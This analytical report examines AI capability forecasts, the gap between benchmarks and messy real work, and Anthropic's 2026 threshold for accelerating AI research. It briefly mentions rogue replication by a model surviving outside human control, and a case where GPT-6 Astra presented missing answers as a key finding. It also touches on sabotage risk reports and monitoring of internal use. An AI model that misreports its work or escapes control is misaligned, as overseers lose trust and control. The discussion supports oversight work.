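Among tasks of similar length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Near a 50% success rate, a drop of that size raises the odds of failure by about 39%, while doubling a task's length raises them by about 80% on METR's suite. One point of messiness therefore lowers success roughly as much as making the task one and a half times as long, and six points roughly as much as making it ten times as long. Even the least messy kind of research paper is roughly six points messier than METR's average task. That much messiness is beyond the messiest task in the data, though, and the messiness score explained only a quarter of the variation it was meant to explain.

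Performance seemed to improve about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is the best direct evidence that messiness lowers performance without slowing progress. But the "messier" group was still fairly tidy compared with real work, and it contained few short tasks. The researchers also based the messiness score on features they expected to trouble the models of the time, so it may fit later models less well.

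The transcripts suggest why models do worse on messier tasks. Without an easy way to check their answers, models often could not determine whether they were correct. They were also slow to look for information. In one task, they guessed how an interface worked and opened the manual only after an error, although the instructions gave the manual's location.

Making a task messier can slow people down without making it harder for a model. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, scrambled the file names and gave less information about where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions named an "AR report" but the file used the name "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase in the instructions, found nothing and guessed. It searched more widely when the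 instructions were vaguer.

### Developers working with AI

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers did real programming tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that some of the time AI saved went on repeatedly fixing the same minor breaches of coding conventions.

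The trial shows that a model with a time horizon of about an hour may not save time on hour-long jobs. It doesn't show how much to reduce the time horizon, because it measured people working with AI, and a developer can lose time supervising a model that could have done half the tasks alone.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February 2026, METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) called the resulting data an unreliable signal. The comparison required developers to work without AI, and many no longer wanted to. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that some choices about what to include depended on whether developers expected AI to speed up the work. If a trial leaves out the tasks that AI helps with most, it will underestimate the benefit. Many developers were also running AI agents on several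 tasks at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

Some posts said the new trial showed an 18% productivity gain, but Bowley points out that METR did not conclude this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

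### Automatic scores and human judgement

A smaller METR study, *Research Update* (2025), helps explain the slowdown in the first trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour, attempted 18 tasks from two of the software projects in the trial. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the model's code with automatic tests written by those developers, then reviewed a sample by hand to see whether the projects could accept the code without substantial extra work.

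The code passed the automatic tests in 38% (±19 points) of attempts. This is roughly what the time horizon would predict, so the core programming was no harder than in METR's suite. But none of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed was acceptable as it stood. The four that had passed the automatic tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a functional fault that the automatic tests had missed.

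METR estimated that the four would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original work took. The model's work was therefore useful, though instructing it and reading its code would use up some of the time saved. These estimates are very rough, and METR's reviewers had not written the original code. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the model ran in a basic scaffold, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

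It may also be smaller for the dangers that an autonomy assessment covers. An AI system running independently of humans would need its code to work but would not need a maintainer to approve the formatting. METR raised the possibility that such standards matter less when AI does the programming, but thought this somewhat unlikely because good documentation and tests become more useful as a project grows.

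### Epoch AI's own work

More recent models still fall short when people judge their work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models that had attempted tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

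An October round had used the same approach. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI listed the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet, then counted how many each model's work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest.

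One of the failures is especially relevant to AI research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A success rate on well-defined coding tasks would give little information about this kind of mistake.

No model passed any task, but this is less striking because Epoch AI had already dropped a task that a model could do. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and partly automated the work. If Epoch AI keeps removing the tasks that models can do, no model will ever pass any that remain, however much work AI takes over.

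### The objection and the reply

These studies support the objection that tests overstate what models can do in real work, and that models will therefore cross a real-world threshold later than the trend predicts. Tests can be expected to overstate ability because developers can train models on gradable tasks. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR argues that to write gradable tasks that don't overstate real performance, an evaluator would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do.

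The note also mentions a problem with task length itself. In a benchmark of paid freelance programming, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track hours of work. The METR researcher who wrote the note does not know why. One critic, in a comment on Transformer, goes further and argues that METR's graph should not change anyone's views, even though it contains some signal.

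The usual reply is that a constant gap delays the crossing without changing the growth rate. Suppose that a model's horizon in real work is its test horizon h divided by a discount k. Then:

time to crossing = D × log₂(H ÷ h) + D × log₂ k

The first term is the original projection, and the second is the delay. A tenfold discount costs 3.3 doublings.

Ten is a reasonable value to try. It matches the rough effect of six points of messiness, and an experiment by Kwa and colleagues gives a similar range. They took issues from one of METR's code repositories and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. For example, adding simple comments to ten files took staff under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and no model completed the job in about 30 attempts. A horizon measured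 in staff hours would therefore be much shorter than one measured in contractor hours. The experiment covered only a handful of issues, most of them very short.

| Discount | Doublings lost | Delay if horizons double every 105 days | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 11 months | 14 months | 23 months |
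| 18 | 4.2 | 14 months | 18 months | 29 months |

With a 40-hour test horizon in September 2026 and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the projected horizon reached a working month in June 2027. A tenfold discount moves that date to August 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, the discount moves it from November 2027 to October 2029. These delays matter a great deal to a company planning its security, but the company still needs to plan.

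The discount belongs in the calculation only if the threshold refers to real work. If an assessor has already raised the threshold because tests are easier than real work, applying the discount too would count the same gap twice.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the gap, k, stays constant. A changing gap would alter the growth rate in real work. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, halving the horizon would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. The table below shows the effect of a changing gap when the test horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 4.3 months, and the real-work horizon starts at 4 hours.

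| What happens to the tenfold gap | Doubling time in real work | Time until a 167-hour horizon in real work |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 4.3 months | 23 months |
| It widens to about 21-fold in a year | 7 months | 38 months |
| It closes steadily over a year | 2 months | 11 months |

If the gap closes within a year, the discount delays the crossing by less than two months. Meanwhile, real-world ability would grow far faster than the test results suggest.

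### Signs that the gap is widening or closing

The most direct evidence would come from repeating METR's 2025 comparison with each new generation of models. The gap would be widening if more code passed the automatic tests but reviewers still rejected nearly all of it, and closing if the time needed to fix code that passes the tests fell from a third of the original working time towards zero. Repeated trials with developers could also show this, but only if enough of them agreed to work without AI. METR is considering automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as one alternative.

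The Remote Labor Index provides a short series of results judged by people. It covers 240 freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8% eight months later.

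On METR's suite, an improvement from 2.5% to 15.8% would take about 3.4 doublings of the horizon. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives only 1.9 doublings in eight months, so by this measure the gap was closing. But the comparison is weak because the newer models had better scaffolds, much of the work was outside software, and the length of a freelance job may not affect success the way task length does on METR's suite.

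In Epoch AI's two rounds, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. If the rounds are comparable, the gap may be closing at Anthropic but not at OpenAI, and applying a single discount to the whole industry would hide that difference.

METR suggests that the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier if AI judges can replace automatic grading for messy or subjective work, because developers could then train models directly on such work. A developer would learn whether this works before outside tests showed the effect. The evidence so far fits a constant or narrowing gap better than a widening one, but no group has tracked the same messy tasks long enough to establish a growth rate.

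### Whether METR's extra margin lasts

METR instead cited the gap between tests and messy work as one reason to consider the upper bound in its November 2025 forecast conservative. With a tenfold reduction, the forecast's ceiling of 20 hours on the tests would become about two hours in messy work.

This margin shrinks as real-world performance improves, but METR's conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the gap closed completely, a model at the ceiling would have a 20-hour horizon in real work, which METR had already considered too low for either threat. The argument holds as long as models do no better in the real operation than on tests of the same length.

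Relying on this margin would stop being safe if an assessor used it to extend the forecast. At a 4.3-month doubling time, a tenfold discount seems to justify extending a six-month verdict by another 14 months, to 20. Suppose that the test horizon reached 20 hours after six months, as the ceiling allowed, but the gap between the test and real-work horizons closed steadily over the first year. The real-work horizon would then pass 20 hours after about nine months, and the verdict would be wrong for the remaining 11 or so. METR did not extend its forecast in this way.

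Using the margin to excuse other errors carries the same risk. If treating cheating and faulty tasks differently pushed a projection above the ceiling, an assessor could dismiss the excess by arguing that real work is harder. The verdict would then depend on a gap that nobody measures regularly.

The margin is probably less dependable for AI research automation than for rogue replication. An AI company can make its research less messy by documenting its code, writing automated tests and dividing projects into parts with clear goals. It also has a strong commercial reason to do so. A model trying to survive outside human control would have no such help, and the people searching for it would try to make its work harder.

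## Anthropic's 2026 threshold for the pace of progress

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 includes a threshold based on how fast the company's models improve. Anthropic declared that threshold met four months later. AI that speeds up a company's research, including the messy parts, should make its models improve faster. A company using this kind of threshold therefore doesn't have to guess how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it is dangerous, or how much to discount its results because real work is messier.

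### Observed or expected doubling

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI has automated some of the research. The second condition covers acceleration short of full automation, a case that METR (2026) had found missing from the company's February report.

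Three conditions define the second case:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" computing power grows ninefold. At twice the rate, it would grow about 81-fold. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

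Even an observed doubling in the rate of progress is a conclusion about a series of models, because a single model has no rate of progress. The July policy uses the word "expects", so Anthropic can also cross the threshold based on a forecast. Suppose that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.6 times the earlier rate and it expects the next two to raise that to 2.2. Under the policy, the threshold can be met immediately, even though observed progress alone would not meet it.

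Zinner explains that a developer might want this because the research behind benchmark scores is already finished by the time the scores show faster progress. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. If scores lagged research by six months, a company that waited for them would learn that its pace had doubled only after six months at the new pace, when it had already made a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

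But Anthropic did not specify how soon it must expect the doubling or how confident it must be. Two people who agreed on every number in a forecast could still disagree about whether the threshold was met if one looked six months ahead and the other two years. It is also unclear whether a doubling that Anthropic considers 55% likely would count.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic's stated position changed several times between August and November.

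| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Risk report on models as of 15 July | Research has sped up, but by less than a factor of two |
| 1 September | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model's effect on research is in line with current trends |
| 26 October | Prospectus for selling shares to the public | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
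| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the August assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

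METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic had told the public that the figure was less than two, which is correct, but the difference is only 1.5%, and no measure of AI progress is nearly that precise. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. These positions are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

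In the September card, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low partly because the model's contribution to research was in line with current trends. This comparison can mislead, because if progress is already accelerating, a model can be on trend and still bring the company closer to the threshold.

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it had not based the determination on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

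The Mythos 5.2 card, dated the day before, is consistent with this because it concerns one model. Its "no" on the first case, replacing the whole research staff, is well supported. Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to doing this. METR (2026), which tested the model before its release, found it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. It recorded these observations on 23 September, before it had finished its more thorough investigation of the company, and Anthropic could edit the published summary.

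The card's conclusion is harder to interpret in the second case. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* because METR had just estimated that progress at Anthropic was nearly twice as fast as before. The objection is fair, although it doesn't prove the card wrong about Mythos 5.2. Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends on the whole series of models, so clearing the latest one does little to answer that question. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by stating in the card that it expected to meet the threshold anyway.

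Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing also did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, what acceleration it expected from them or when. Without these details, outsiders will not be able to tell later whether the forecast was right.

### What Anthropic has to do now

Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to carry out security projects and keep complete logs of AI development. It also plans to check its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings and trying to fool its own auditing methods. Its staff should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Future risk reports should describe progress on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside expert. Under the policy's schedule,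 the next report is due by mid-February 2027.

None of these plans requires Anthropic to pause research or withhold a model. Two stronger obligations apply only to a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The first is the full external review of a heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic based its November determination on future models and cleared the current one, so it could argue that this requirement doesn't apply yet, although its general plans include an outside review.

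The second obligation applies if Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and must delay development and deployment as needed. The words "will imminently develop" mean that a forecast can trigger this obligation. But evidence of a clear lead would be hard to find. A week after the declaration, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, which is a different threshold but suggests that Anthropic was not far ahead.

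A verdict based on expectations therefore had weaker consequences in November than the same verdict on a released model would have. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

### METR's investigation

METR provides the best outside evidence on whether Anthropic's expectation was reasonable. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

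Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR dated each model from when most employees could use it, to put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025, AECI had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

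That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Lewis's objection about the scale of AI capability matters more here than it did for predicting crossing dates. Suppose a model's horizon goes from 1 hour to 2 hours in one year and from 2 hours to 8 hours in the next. The pace of progress doubled if we count doublings (one, then two), but rose sixfold if we count hours gained (one, then six). A threshold defined as a doubling of the pace therefore depends on the choice of scale.

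When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. The index may have underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make their successors' gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the lower figure less informative about Anthropic.

METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared the past year with the average over the preceding 19 months, while the policy's threshold is twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained without significant AI help. If that fastest rate were 20% above METR's average (an invented figure), a 1.9-fold acceleration would be about 1.6-fold under the policy. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic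 had already crossed the threshold. Because the estimate is 1.9 and the baselines differ, the public figures alone don't establish an observed doubling, though they make an expected one quite plausible.

### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate where the redactions mattered. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A company worried about a race might give that reason in good faith, but the reason also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

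The most important redaction for the November determination covered forecasts of how future models would score, the kind of evidence Anthropic said it had relied on. METR saw some of these forecasts, but readers have to trust its judgement, a situation METR acknowledged was far from ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it hard to determine exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

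### Other explanations for the faster pace

AECI could rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research. The simplest is more computing power, but METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

A single jump could also make progress appear to accelerate. If an index normally gains 10 points a year, a one-off improvement worth 9 extra points would make that year's rate look 1.9 times as fast, but the rate would then return to normal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support this account, with the jump occurring at Claude Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Adding the unreleased models weakened the case for a single jump and raised the estimated acceleration from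 about 1.7 to 1.9. A slow period before October 2025 could still exaggerate the change, since it would lower the rate against which METR compared the past year.

Hiring is harder to exclude. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more of them. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025 but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

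Anthropic's August report gave a similar account, in which other factors started the acceleration in 2025 and AI helped keep it going. The 80% figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. However, the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for much of a doubling, and a share much lower than 80% might meet that requirement.

### How much faster the researchers must be

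Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. The argument has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from computing power and from better algorithms. If the pace doubles while computing power grows only as fast as before, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, an 81-fold gain with the usual tripling of computing power requires a 27-fold gain from algorithms. That is three years' worth in one.
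2. Better algorithms require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, using a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas. With no extra computing power, four times as much research work then only doubles the pace of discovery, and nine times as much triples it. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast, so researchers would have to be 4 to 9 times as fast.
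3. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Faster progress uses these up sooner, so AI must provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that researchers would now need to be about 10 times as fast.

A tenfold speed-up would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. This is worth more than having ten times as many staff, because larger teams spend more time on coordination. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied a similar definition to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, and argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be providing that much at the time.

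The result depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. Let s be the overall pace compared with the earlier one, and suppose that computing power originally contributed a third of progress, which matches the lower end of Cotra's range in the first step. The first two steps then give:

researcher speed-up = (1.5s − 0.5)²

| Overall pace, s | Where the figure comes from | Researcher speed-up needed |
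|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not have surprised METR | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | AECI with all developers' models | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | AECI with Anthropic's models | 5.5 |
| 3 | High figure that would not have surprised METR | 16 |

These figures omit the third step, which would raise them. But they also assume that AI caused all of the acceleration, which makes them too high. An error of about a third in s can change the answer by a factor of two or three.

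Cotra points out that a tenfold speed-up fits what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This agreement is weak support, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

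### Whether the speed-up compounds

Cotra's projection of superintelligence within a year depends on each speedup in progress leading to further speedups. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next major advance takes six months and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The advances then take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and their total never exceeds a year, however many there are.

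Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation, and it could fail even if the previous argument is right. Experiments need computing power, and Cobb-Douglas is a generous assumption about how far extra research work can replace it. It sets σ, the elasticity of substitution used earlier for research tasks, to 1. If σ is lower, a shortage of computing power eventually stops extra work from helping. The table compares Cotra's assumption with a σ of 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. It again attributes a third of the original progress to computing power and leaves out the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

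| Researcher speed-up | Overall pace if σ is 1 | Overall pace if σ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 120 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

If researchers are 12 times as fast, both assumptions give a pace within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the present data can't show which is closer to the truth. But making researchers another ten times as fast would almost triple the pace with a σ of 1, and add less than a fifth with a σ of 0.6. With a σ of 0.6, no amount of further help could raise the pace above about 2.2 times the original. In that case, Anthropic's expectation of a doubling could be correct and Cotra's date badly wrong.

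Researchers disagreed about this well before the investigation. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some economic models predict that automation would compress many years of progress into months. Low forecasts of the speed-up have had a poor record since then. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which supports Cotra's view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

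AECI is built from benchmarks, which mostly consist of well-specified tasks. If models are improving twice as fast on those tasks but more slowly at choosing what to study, judgement could become the bottleneck without the index showing it. A threshold based on pace would then still have the messy-work problem it was supposed to avoid, because of how pace is measured.

The next few models should provide a better test than any of these arguments. If acceleration compounds, AECI should soon rise at well over twice its old rate. If a shortage of computing power is limiting research, the increase should settle near twice the old rate. Anthropic will have the scores of its unreleased models before outsiders do, and can redact them.

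## Whether projections belong in a release decision

In November, Anthropic declared its threshold met because of what it "expects" from future models, but this did not oblige it to withhold anything. Forecasts could play a bigger part in release decisions, either by giving a developer a reason to hold back a model that is safe in itself or by requiring it to start building safeguards for later models while it releases this one. The arguments for counting forecasts support early preparation much better than they support holding back a safe model.

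### The case for counting forecasts

The case has three premises:

1. A model can cause harm inside the company before its release.
2. Safeguards can take longer to build than the next model.
3. The trend is predictable enough to act on.

If all three are true, a developer that waits until a model is ready for release before assessing its dangers will sometimes be too late. Developers can use a forecast to decide when to start the assessment.

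METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just beforehand is not an adequate way to manage risk. An assessment tied to public releases would have missed "Model 2", an unreleased model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

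However, this premise may only show that developers should assess models sooner. IAPS, a think tank, proposes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover a model that already exists, so it would not need a forecast.

A thorough assessment takes time. The analysis for Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4, took six months and required information from hundreds of people (Bowman 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the best models' time horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in that period. A first attempt is bound to be slow, though, and METR published its review of the later report on Claude Opus 4.6 only a month after that model came out. The first premise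 therefore supports earlier assessment in every case, but it supports forecasting only if assessments remain slow compared with the models' progress.

The Opus 4 report also supports the second premise. It lists several safeguards that Anthropic considered feasible in the short term but had not finished. One was automatic monitoring of most internal use, which Anthropic thought could cut the risk more than tenfold if the monitor could also intervene. Anthropic released three more models before it finalised the report.

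AI might close this gap by speeding up work on safeguards too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that AI systems leave extensive logs for people to audit and could help build better oversight tools. But they warn that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Companies could spend the time AI saves on making models more capable, and institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology.

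A company can start a security project at any time, but tying the project to a release has a practical advantage. A delayed release costs the company money, so staff are less likely to postpone a safeguard that a release depends on than one that appears only in an internal plan.

METR relied on the third premise for its six-month verdict in November 2025. It had written about scaling safeguards to "measured or forecasted" abilities earlier that year, in its comments on the US government's AI Action Plan. The most serious objection is Lewis's point that no known rule converts a time horizon in hours into an estimate of harm. A developer might predict the next model's time horizon correctly and still not know whether the model will be dangerous.

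A forecast with a large error can still guide preparation, however. Suppose that a safeguard takes nine months to build and a model is forecast to cross the threshold in 6 to 18 months. If the company starts now, the safeguard will be at most three months late, or it will sit idle for up to nine months. If the company waits until a model crosses the threshold, the safeguard will be nine months late. IFP, a US think tank, similarly considers some government preparation for automated AI research worthwhile, despite substantial uncertainty about how much AI progress will accelerate and what risks would follow.

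How accurate a forecast has to be depends on what the developer does with it. A forecast that is good enough to justify starting a security project may be much too weak to justify withholding a model. Building a safeguard too early wastes some money. Withholding a useful model for a year deprives people of whatever it would have done for them, and IFP cautions against slowing AI progress lightly because the benefits could include new cures and faster economic growth.

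### The case against

The opposing case has four premises:

1. Releasing a model adds only that model's risk.
2. Withholding it may not slow the trend.
3. Nobody can check a forecast when the developer makes the decision.
4. A threshold that is always about to be crossed stops guiding action.

European policy reflects the first premise. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of measures that helps companies comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, under the Code's fourth commitment a developer decides whether to proceed by judging the risks "stemming from the model".

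But a release can also affect later models, because it brings in money for research and competitors can learn from the product. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 internal partly because it worried that a release would speed up others, although the model may just have been too specialised to sell. If a release does speed up the trend, the developer should count only that effect. For example, if releasing a model would bring dangerous models forward by two weeks, the developer should count the harm of having them two weeks sooner, since most of the danger in the forecast would arrive anyway.

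Some developers' frameworks already allow for the second premise. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a company considers advancing its own models because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves little if the others continue. At the July meeting, the EU's AI Office told companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

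If every company reasons this way, none will hold back, so the pace of progress depends partly on their own choices. A LessWrong post, *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, argues that a common rule could change those choices. If competitors could use the coding abilities of each other's internal models, each company would have less reason to spend heavily on developing them, and progress would slow without anyone requiring it. But this is an argument for regulation, and a company deciding on a single release can't create such a rule alone. Withholding a model from the public may not even slow the company's own progress, because its researchers can still use the model to build the next one.

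The third problem would have remained even if Anthropic had not redacted its forecasts from METR's October assessment, because nobody could have tested the models the forecasts described. METR had suggested a partial remedy a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which advised Anthropic to make more predictions about model performance in advance to help calibrate expectations and reveal surprises. A company that releases a model every two and a half months could test almost five such predictions a year, and outsiders would know to distrust its next prediction if the previous five had all been too low.

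A record of accurately predicting scores one model ahead would still leave some doubt about the company's projections, because a decision about safeguards may depend on a threshold that is several models away and that no model has crossed.

The fourth premise follows from the speed of the trend. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a one-year forecast would flag every model within a factor of seven of the threshold. At one release every two and a half months, about five models in a row would carry the same warning before one crossed the threshold, and staff could reasonably stop paying attention to it.

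Anthropic found one way around this by promising a sabotage report for every frontier model beyond Opus 4.5. In the report on Opus 4.6, it explained that it wanted "not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments". The company had to write a report for every such model, but it no longer had to decide each time whether the threshold was close enough to matter.

Another solution is to require the company to do something specific when the warning appears, so that the warning remains useful however long it lasts. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends that companies pause at a twofold acceleration of AI progress unless certain protections are in place, because it considers a threefold acceleration potentially very dangerous.

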